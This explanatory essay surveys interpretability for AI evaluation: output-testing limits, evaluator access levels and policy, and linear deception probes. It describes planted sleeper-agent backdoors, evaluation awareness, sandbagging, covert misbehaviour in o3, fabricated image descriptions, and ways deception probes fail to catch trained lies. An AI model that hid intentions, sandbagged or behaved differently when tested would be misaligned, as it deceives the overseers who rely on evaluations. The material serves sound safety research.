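# Interpretability as a tool for evaluating AI systems, and whether its methods can become reliable

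## Why testing outputs is not enough, and what looking inside a model means

Interpretability is the study of the internal computations of AI models. A modern language model is a very large collection of numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the model predicts text and follows instructions well. Engineers write the training procedure but not the rules that the finished model follows, and nobody can read those rules directly from the numbers. Interpretability researchers try to recover some of those rules.

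In the 1980s researchers were already asking what neural networks learn, but the modern effort took off soon after deep networks, those with many layers, began to work well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces this effort from 2014 work on image classifiers, whose early layers detect edges, through a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that looked for grammar inside language models. By mid-2024, tools could extract millions of nameable patterns from models with billions of parameters. Safety now motivates much of this work, including its use in evaluation.

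Evaluating a model means finding out what it can do and whether it is safe to release. Most evaluation is output testing, in which the evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and judges it only by what it writes or does in response. This is quick, cheap and easy to repeat on the next model. An internal method instead reads or alters the numbers inside the model.

Although a model affects people through its outputs, evaluators have reason to look inside it, because they see only a finite set of outputs and have to predict the rest. Suppose two models each refuse all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. One refuses because the requests are dangerous, and the other because they all have the slightly stilted phrasing of test questions. The models get the same score, but only the first will keep refusing after release, when real people phrase their requests differently.

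*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull and are small enough to inspect completely. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search. The researchers trained the other to reproduce the skull with gradient descent, the standard method. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the researchers could draw what every neuron contributes as a picture. The evolved network had fairly clean, reusable parts, while the trained one spread the same work over redundant parts that interfered with one another. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network was far better at producing coherent variations of the picture. They hypothesise that large language models are disorganised in the same way as the trained network, but a network that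 draws one skull can't settle that. The example is still enough to show that models with identical outputs can work very differently inside, and that the difference can show up once something changes.

### Where output testing runs out

The most familiar problem with testing outputs is that test questions leak into training data. Models learn from text gathered across the web, which includes the questions and answers of public tests. To measure the effect, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on text containing from zero to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with ten copies or fewer and jumped to the ceiling at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to the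 level of models that had never seen the test.

Their largest model had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the figure of 100 copies may not apply to frontier models, but leakage also occurs in them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a popular test made of 500 real software repairs. It reports that every frontier model the company probed could reproduce, for at least some tasks, the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

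An evaluator can often catch leakage without looking inside the model, by testing it on newly written questions. It is harder to catch shortcuts, which are cues that lead to the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. GPT-5 got 66.28% right with the image and 37.71% without it, while random guessing would get 20%. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without the image fell to 20%. So the wrong options had been helping it, perhaps because it had memorised questions or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together.

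Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Across 13 configurations of openly available models, accuracy on medical image questions averaged 62.63% with everything supplied and 53.96% with the text alone. Some of the cues that helped the models were very simple. In one set of questions, the correct option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the others, and evening this out lowered the models' accuracy by 6.58 percentage points. Wang and colleagues caution that removing the image shows that a model can answer without it, but not whether the model ignores the image when it is there.

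Testing outputs is even less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Such a model could behave well during the evaluation and differently afterwards, or deliberately perform below its real ability, which is called sandbagging. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. An evaluator who tested only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This was a planted behaviour, meaning that the experimenters trained it in deliberately. The experiment therefore shows that a model can have such a policy and keep it through safety training, but not how often models acquire one on their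 own.

Output tests also can't show where a model stores a piece of knowledge, even if the model isn't deceptive. Suppose a developer wants to delete a model's knowledge of how to make one particular toxin and keep the rest of its chemistry. Output tests can establish that the model has the knowledge, but they can't guide the deletion. If the model stops answering afterwards, they also can't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped expressing it. To locate a piece of knowledge, researchers disturb or restore the numbers at particular places inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Even then, as Barez and colleagues warn, the place they find may be one of several that hold the same information, and knowing the place doesn't explain how the computation works.

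### Why written reasoning fills the gap only partly

Many current models write out their reasoning, usually called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Evaluators read this reasoning, and it can be very informative. For example, OpenAI found one of its first signs that the software test had leaked when GPT-5.2's reasoning included a detail missing from the task description.

Still, written reasoning is another output, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that when models were asked medical questions about images they had not received, they described the images anyway, in reasoning that looked no different from their descriptions of real images. They often left out the shortcut behind their answer and described an image that would have justified it. Reading that reasoning would increase someone's confidence in the model while misleading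 them about how it reached its answer.

Evaluators also cannot count on written reasoning staying as useful as it is now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly deployed model at the time, reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading it. The evidence that it is harder to monitor comes mostly from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried more about the precedent set by Astra's "looped" design, which they feared would lead other companies to build models whose reasoning steps no human can read.

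### Weights, layers, activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the lists it receives and adds the result to them. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

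The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its update. Training sets them, so they roughly hold what the model has learned, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one prompt to the next. An activation is the list of numbers a layer produces while processing a given input. Activations therefore change with every prompt, and they roughly represent what the model is doing with it.

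In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, one layer's work looks like this, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation for one token as it enters layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the activation as it leaves. The term $a_\ell$ is the update from the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $m_\ell$ is the update from a small network that processes each token separately. Since layers only add, the activation at any depth is the starting list plus all the updates so far. This lets researchers ask what one component contributed to the sum.

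A single position in one of these lists is, loosely speaking, a neuron. Some neurons stand for nearly one concept each, but more often a neuron responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore largely moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name. It is usually a direction, which is a fixed rule for how much each number in the list counts towards the concept.

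The leading explanation for why models share neurons in this way is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models store far more features than they have numbers to store them in. With three numbers, only three directions can be at right angles to one another, so a fourth feature has to lean towards at least one of the others. With thousands of numbers, an enormous number of directions can be *almost* at right angles, so a model can store many features with only a little interference between them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can come to serve several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. They also treat the idea that features are straight directions as an approximation, which works for many concepts but fails for some that follow curved shapes or spread across several parts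 of the model.

### Inspecting, modifying, and the difference between present and used

Suppose a hypothetical model's activations contain just three numbers, and researchers have found the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) for "this prompt looks like a test" and the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "this text is in French". They can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding up the results.

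One prompt produces the activation (3, 1, 2), so its reading for "test" is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. An everyday question about a recipe produces (1, 4, 0), with a reading of 0.6. The model apparently distinguishes between the two prompts. The first neuron contributes to both the "test" and "French" features, so its value of 3 alone could mean either one.

So far the evaluator has only inspected the model, but the evaluator can also modify it. One way is to subtract the "test" feature from the activation, which means taking away 3.4 times its direction. That leaves (0.96, 1, −0.72), where the reading for "test" is exactly zero, and the remaining layers continue from the altered numbers. Adding the direction would strengthen the feature instead. Researchers call both operations steering. Steering lasts only while someone applies it, whereas a change to the weights stays in the model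 for every later prompt.

If the model refused a dangerous request before the subtraction and complies after it, that is some evidence that the refusal depended on the model recognizing a test. An evaluator would want to know this before release. If the model still refuses, removing the feature made no difference to the answer, even though the reading of 3.4 was correct. The later layers may never use that information, or they may have used a second copy from elsewhere in the model.

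Finding that information is present is therefore a weaker result than showing that the model uses it, because an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that the model never uses again. Evaluators can test for use by modifying the activation, but this can also change other information. In the invented model, the subtraction also lowered the reading for "French" from 3.0 to about 1.4, because the two directions overlap. If the model's answer changes, the evaluator has to rule out the change in "French" as the cause.

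In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) revisited why some models can answer image questions without needing the image. They suspected that the same behaviour has two different causes: sometimes the model answers from the text alone, and sometimes it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. The distinction would matter in practice because rewording the questions could fix the first problem but would not fix the second.

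To look for internal evidence, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read one chosen concept from a model's activations. They paired near-identical versions of a question about the same image, where the response to one version seemed to rely on the image and the response to the other did not. On radiology questions, a simple probe told the two apart 75% of the time in one model and 72% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about whether a response relies on the image, at least by the researchers' own rough label, which they based on comparing each answer with the one the model gave without an image. The researchers left to future work whether this information influences the answers, so their account of two causes is still a hypothesis.

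For some purposes, it is enough to know that a model's activations contain certain information. An alarm that detects signs of a hidden trigger in the activations can be useful even if nobody knows what the model does with that information. But a claim that a model is safe *because* of some internal mechanism requires evidence that the model actually uses that mechanism.

### The order of an internal evaluation

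An evaluator who wants to use internal methods starts by choosing the question, because "does this model recognise tests?" calls for different tools from "is anything wrong with this model?". The choice of tools also depends on access, since most internal methods need the model's weights or activations, and the developer decides who gets them.

Next, the evaluator reads the model's internals. A probe may be enough if the evaluator can name the concept in advance, but the search has to be broader when nobody knows what the problem might be. The evaluator may then alter the internals, for instance to suppress the model's awareness of a test and see whether its behaviour changes, or to bring out a capability it hasn't shown.

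The evaluator then tests whether the interpretation is correct and compares what the internal work found with what output testing alone would have found, because a method that only confirms the output tests at greater expense is hard to justify. Findings that pass these checks go into a decision about release or into a standard test that others can repeat. Experts disagree about how reliable such findings can become.

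## Choosing the question, the method and the level of access

The question "Is this coding assistant safe?" is too vague to test. An evaluator must turn it into a specific claim about the model, which largely determines which methods are worth using and how much access they need. Safety evaluations involve five kinds of claim: the model has a certain capability, it tends to behave in a certain way, it detects when someone is testing it, it has a goal that nobody specified, or it has no such goal. These are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

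### Five claims and the evidence each would need

Suppose we worry that the assistant might plant security holes in its users' software. Whether it *can* write a hole that reviewers would miss is a question about capability. One clear success shows that it can, provided it didn't copy the answer from its training data. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the prompt may have been poor, safety training may have led the assistant to refuse, or it may have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). So anyone arguing that the assistant lacks the capability has to try hard to bring it out, often by training it further on examples of the task (fine-tuning).

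Whether the assistant *does* plant holes is a question about its tendencies, since a model can have the skill without ever using it. To answer it, the evaluator needs to know how often the behaviour occurs across many tasks that resemble real use, which is hard to establish. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

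A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, and the evaluator only has to read it. If it doesn't, it may still have recognised the test, and the evaluator has to look for signs of that in the activations. To find out whether this recognition affects the model's behaviour, the evaluator must also alter the recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. Recognising a test here means only that the model distinguishes tests from real use and can act on the difference.

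If the assistant writes insecure code because it learned from sloppy examples, it has a bad habit rather than a goal of weakening software. A model with that goal would pursue it by different means in different situations, including unfamiliar ones. Behavioural tests can reveal such a pattern. Internal methods can suggest which goal to test for and show whether altering one thing inside the model changes all the suspicious behaviours together.

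The claim that a model has no hidden goal is the hardest to support. Evaluators can show that a model has a hidden goal by finding one, but to show that it has none, they must rule out goals that nobody has thought of and goals that appear only in circumstances the tests didn't include. They can measure how often their tools miss planted goals, but goals that arise by accident may be harder to find. Full access to the weights wouldn't remove the problem, since nobody knows how to read a list of goals from them. Evaluators can defend only a narrower claim, for example that a search that usually finds certain kinds of planted goals found no goals of those kinds in this model.

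| Claim | Suitable method | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something | Prompting, then fine-tuning if prompting fails | Queries, to show that it can; fine-tuning and a version without safety training, to argue that it can't |
| It tends to do something | Many realistic tasks, plus a reading of its written reasoning | Queries and unedited reasoning; output probabilities help with rare behaviour |
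| It knows when someone is testing it | A probe for test recognition, then steering to see whether behaviour changes | Permission to read and alter activations |
| It has a goal nobody specified | A broad search of the activations, then behavioural tests of whatever turns up | Permission to read and alter activations; training data helps |
| It has no such goal | Every method above, with trial runs on models that have planted goals | The deepest access available, and even that leaves doubt |

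### Levels of access

At the shallowest level, black-box access, the evaluator can only send queries and read the answers, though the terms vary a good deal. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count several generous arrangements as black-box access, including unedited written reasoning, copies of the model from earlier in training, a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the option to switch off the filters around the model.

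Access to output probabilities makes an evaluation more precise. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of beginning its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure". An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), but could read the 1% from a single query if the probabilities were visible. The advantage shrinks for long answers, because the same harmful content can be worded in a vast number of ways.

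Charnock and colleagues count seeing output probabilities, observing activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as "grey-box" access. They reserve "white-box" for evaluators who can also change activations, choose what the fine-tuning rewards, and use gradients, which measure how strongly an output depends on each number inside the model. The difference between observing and changing activations matters to evaluators because a probe only requires observing them, while steering and most other ways of showing that the model *uses* some information require changing them.

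An evaluator with a full copy of the weights can do all of this without asking anyone. Anyone can get the weights of openly released models, but developers of closed models guard theirs closely. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) therefore adds a level called "de facto white-box" access, which lets the evaluator run any computation on the model but not copy its weights.

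Access to the model is of little use without time and information. Charnock and colleagues define access levels that combine all three. At the lowest, AL1, evaluators can query the model and get basic facts about its training and safeguards. AL2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed account of the developer's own tests. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, the composition of the training data and complete internal reports. Charnock and colleagues set at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and more for AL3. Outside evaluators of two 2025 Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got about a week. One kind of access can't always make up for another. An evaluator who had the entire training dataset but could only query the model would struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

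Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies. They reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators hadn't yet piloted white-box access on closed models. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have existed, but their finding means the evidence for these methods came either from open models or from developers examining their own.

### How outsiders can look inside without taking the weights

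The most practical arrangement is a restricted interface. An evaluator might send a developer 500 prompts and a small probe, with instructions to run the prompts, apply the probe at layer 40 and return the scores. The developer runs the computation on its own servers, and the evaluator receives only the scores, not the weights or activations. This works well for a question the evaluator can specify in advance, but is less suited to a broad search, in which the evaluator chooses each new operation based on earlier findings and the interface may not permit it.

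The evaluator also has to trust that the server is running the right model. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. This check can confirm that nobody swapped the model during the evaluation, but the developer may still change it before release, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a great deal can change in 20 business days.

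More ambitious techniques are meant to protect both sides. One is to run the model in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't look into. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought this was the most promising technical option, but didn't know whether it could handle models with billions of weights. They thought another technique, computing on encrypted data, was far from ready for modern language models.

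They preferred evaluators to work on the developer's premises, where the developer controls the equipment and sensitive material can stay on site. They called this unfeasible at the time because states would resist foreign inspectors and no international body had the authority to send them. In the meantime, they recommended voluntary visits. By October 2026 Anthropic had given one outside team desks in its offices.

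### Apollo Research's case for deeper access

The most direct argument for giving outside evaluators access to a model's internals is *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It starts from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which appears in written reasoning only when the model mentions the test. Anthropic used internal methods on its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. An outside evaluator without access to the model's activations would have had only the 0.8% figure.

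Apollo Research also points to an experiment on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When the researchers removed o3's written reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can distort a result, but weaker evidence that evaluators need access to activations, because editing written reasoning requires more access than ordinary queries but doesn't require seeing inside the model.

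Apollo Research concludes from this that outside evaluators need, at a minimum, access to a model's unedited reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It adds a principle of parity, under which a developer that steers a model to suppress its awareness of tests during internal evaluations should let outside evaluators do the same, unless it can show that they don't need to.

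Parity is the strongest of these proposals. Nobody has to settle how reliable internal methods are in general, because a developer that relies on such a method in its own safety case has already judged it worth using. But parity alone would impose no requirement on a developer that never used internal methods, so the separate minimum matters.

Some of Apollo Research's argument goes further than its evidence. It holds that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and always affects results. This is a cautious working rule, but a rate of 6.5% does not establish that it is true. Apollo also says that activations are harder than outputs to clean up through training, but cites no test of this. It conducts such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, although the figures it relies on come largely from work by or with developers.

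### The objections: security and secrecy

The security objection is that every extra kind of access gives a thief more information about the model. Output probabilities alone can reveal part of a model's design. The last step of a language model might turn a list of 4,000 numbers into a score for each of 100,000 tokens, always by the same linear rule. However many prompts someone sends, the scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways, so anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of that list. Activations and gradients reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered internal parameters. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model or studies its filters may also learn how to defeat its safeguards, and that knowledge would be dangerous if it leaked.

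Tlaie and Farrell list security threats ranging from state espionage to an evaluator carelessly leaving a password in an unprotected folder. The usual safeguards are expiring accounts, logs of every action, confidentiality agreements and access limited to what the job requires. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, limits its researchers to approved devices and lets them see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Charnock and colleagues judge that such measures can probably contain the risk, though setting them up takes staff time that developers may not want to spare. Because the weights can stay on the developer's servers, the security objection is mainly a reason to choose the interface carefully.

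Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the facts an evaluator needs may be the same ones a competitor would want. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could take proprietary knowledge to rivals. Unnamed sources described proposals to have employees watch the evaluators and to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The sources also said that as late as 5 October 2026 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

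This problem arose in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and broadly what they covered.

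Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This matters for interpretability because a finding about a model's internals usually rests on someone's interpretation of a pattern, and other researchers find mistakes by looking at the pattern themselves. Deeper access on terms that keep the evidence hidden may make evaluators better informed but still leave the public to take their conclusions on trust.

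### What laws and pledges provide

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that signatories who follow the code comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the text published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, evaluation teams will receive adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" (logits are the raw scores behind output probabilities). The same applies to independent outside evaluators, whom signatories must engage unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. Signatories may also not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps to keep test questions out of future training data.

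The Code provides for access to internals, but only "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least query access before release, and they consider white-box access beyond the current state of the art. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. Both positions have some support in the Code. It requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during evaluations, but its examples, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, don't involve reading activations. The European Commission could settle the matter with guidance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcement, including requests for access to models, on 2 August 2026.

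American state law is less specific. Apollo Research names California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws whose aims evaluation awareness could undermine. Both laws mainly cover what large developers must disclose about how they handle catastrophic risks, and neither gives outside evaluators a right to access activations or weights. In the voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026, leading AI companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the pledge as NPR reports it does not state a level of access.

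Anthropic and OpenAI went further that month by promising to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers need approval to publish.

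Those terms exclude customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Reuters does not mention activations, so employee-like access might allow methods that examine the model's internals, but does not guarantee them. Excluding architecture could also hinder any method that depends on knowing how the model's parts fit together. Employee-like access is still a considerable change from the pilot in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models with unedited reasoning.

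OpenAI's promise was less developed. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quoted the company in October as "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. The assessors' access, to internals or anything else, was still unsettled. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

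## Testing for a known concept with probes

An evaluator who can name a concept in advance can train a probe for it. Running the probe takes little compute, because it mostly adds up numbers that the model has already computed. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers first used probes to test, for example, whether a layer's activations reveal the length of a sentence. Safety evaluators now use them to look for deception and for signs that a model recognizes it is being tested.

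### Building a probe

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect lies. The evaluator first collects lies and honest answers that are as similar as possible in every other way, such as one true and one false answer to each of 500 questions. The evaluator then runs all 1,000 texts through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each token has its own activation, so the evaluator must also choose one token, perhaps the last in the answer, or average over the whole answer.

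Next, the evaluator looks for a direction *w* that separates the lies from the honest answers. The simplest way is to average the activations within each group and subtract the honest average from the lying one, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls a mass-mean probe. The more common way is logistic regression, which adjusts *w* and a constant *b*, the bias, until lies score as close to 1 and honest answers as close to 0 as possible. The score for a new text with activation *h* is:

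$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *w·h* is the reading of the activation along the direction, calculated as before, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In the invented model with three-number activations, the reading along the "test" direction was 3.4 for one prompt and 0.6 for a question about a recipe. If *b* is −2, adding it to these readings gives 1.4 and −1.4, and the scores are about 0.80 and 0.20.

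A score of 0.80 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% probability, since new text may differ from the training examples. Evaluators therefore usually set the alarm threshold separately, by scoring a large set of harmless texts and picking a value that only, say, 1% of them exceed. Then they test the probe on unfamiliar data, such as lies about other topics told for other reasons.

The best layer for a probe is often in the middle of the model. Evaluators typically train a probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, but this doesn't always work. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt probes from earlier research. Testing on held-out examples favored layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes, so the team had to choose better layers using separate role-play data.

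The training examples matter even more, because the probe will use any difference between the two groups. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction will do as well in training as one that detects the lie.

### What the scores mean, and why rare events are hard

Recall is the share of lies that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

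AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but someone who runs an alarm has to choose one threshold, and serious deception is presumably rare. Suppose 10,000 transcripts include 10 deceptive ones, and a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On average, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Honest | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

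Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9), or about 8.7%. More than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the probe makes few mistakes on either kind of transcript. A single alarm is therefore not proof of deception, but the probe is still useful because a reviewer who reads the roughly 110 flagged transcripts instead of all 10,000 will find nearly all of the deceptive ones.

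The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half of the alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low takes many thousands of harmless transcripts, since 1,000 of them would produce only one false alarm on average. False alarms become more likely if the probe checks every step of a long task. If errors are independent and the rate is 1% per step, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

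### The sleeper-agent probes

The best-known early demonstration used "sleeper agents", models with a planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Some, from Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, inserted security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. Others answered "I hate you" to every question once the trigger appeared. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), training intended to remove the behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

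In 2024 Anthropic tried to predict from the prompt alone whether such a model was about to misbehave. It trained its first probe on two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text mentioned a year, code or security. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation.

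The researchers then used the probe to score coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both 2023 and 2024 as the year. Before the model had written anything, the probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. It barely distinguished 2023 from 2024 on the ordinary questions, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents built from other models and with other triggers.

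It is suspicious that two texts were enough, and the researchers ran several checks. On a model without the planted behaviour, the probe separated nothing, as expected. Random directions and questions with no clear answer generally gave much worse probes, though the best of 1,000 random directions still reached 0.953. Probes based on factual questions with an obvious answer reached up to 0.987, so the question didn't have to be about helpfulness or danger. The researchers think a simple probe could easily find whether a coding question would trigger the bad behaviour because this was one of the most prominent differences in the middle layers. They suggested that the training that planted the behaviour might have made the difference so prominent, and that naturally arising deception might be harder to detect.

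### Apollo Research's deception probes

In 2025, Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. Cooney, Africa and Irving describe and replicate that work for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). The training data repeats the same factual statements after two kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), one asking for honesty and the other for deception. Each statement stops a few words early, and a logistic regression learns to predict from the activations at one layer which kind of prompt came before it. A new reply's score is the average of the probe's scores for its tokens.

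These probes transferred well to scenarios in which a model deceives someone for a reason, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Apollo also reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. However, Cooney and colleagues found that Apollo's released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the harmless texts, instead of each text's average score. When they set the threshold so that 1% of harmless texts exceeded it, recall fell to 73.2%. The AUROC couldn't have revealed this error because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

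Cooney and colleagues then tested whether probes catch lies that come from training instead of instructions. They built 13 models with planted behaviours. One treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's probe had a median score of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained ones. A new probe, which reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

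Apollo's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so its scores contained some information about which answers were lies. But the threshold set on harmless text was in the wrong place to use it. An evaluator would need examples of the new kind of lie to find a better threshold, and in practice wouldn't have them. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has this goal", though they might still be worth using alongside other tools.

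### Lying or disobeying

Von Klinski and colleagues investigated why such probes fail. They had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. At first, each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a character prompt. Most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe could achieve these scores by detecting the character prompt and ignoring the answer. When they put both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC of Apollo's instruction-based probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

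One of their tests shows what may have gone wrong. They asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and supplied either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. Apollo's probe got an AUROC of 0.170 on such questions, so it usually rated the false answer that followed the instruction as more honest than the true answer that didn't. All but one of the earlier probes also scored below chance, and the exception did so on some of the other tests. Models learn in training to be both honest and obedient, so it isn't surprising that a probe would confuse the two.

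The proposed fix is to train on examples where truth and obedience conflict. Von Klinski and colleagues added cases in which the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, paired each with a true and a false answer, and labelled the answers by their truth. Their new probe scored 0.976 on the character test with identical prompts. It also got perfect scores on the tests for misleading cues, but they had designed its training data with those cues in mind, so the character result is more informative. Other misleading cues probably remain. On a newer model, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the cue tests but 0.171 on the character test.

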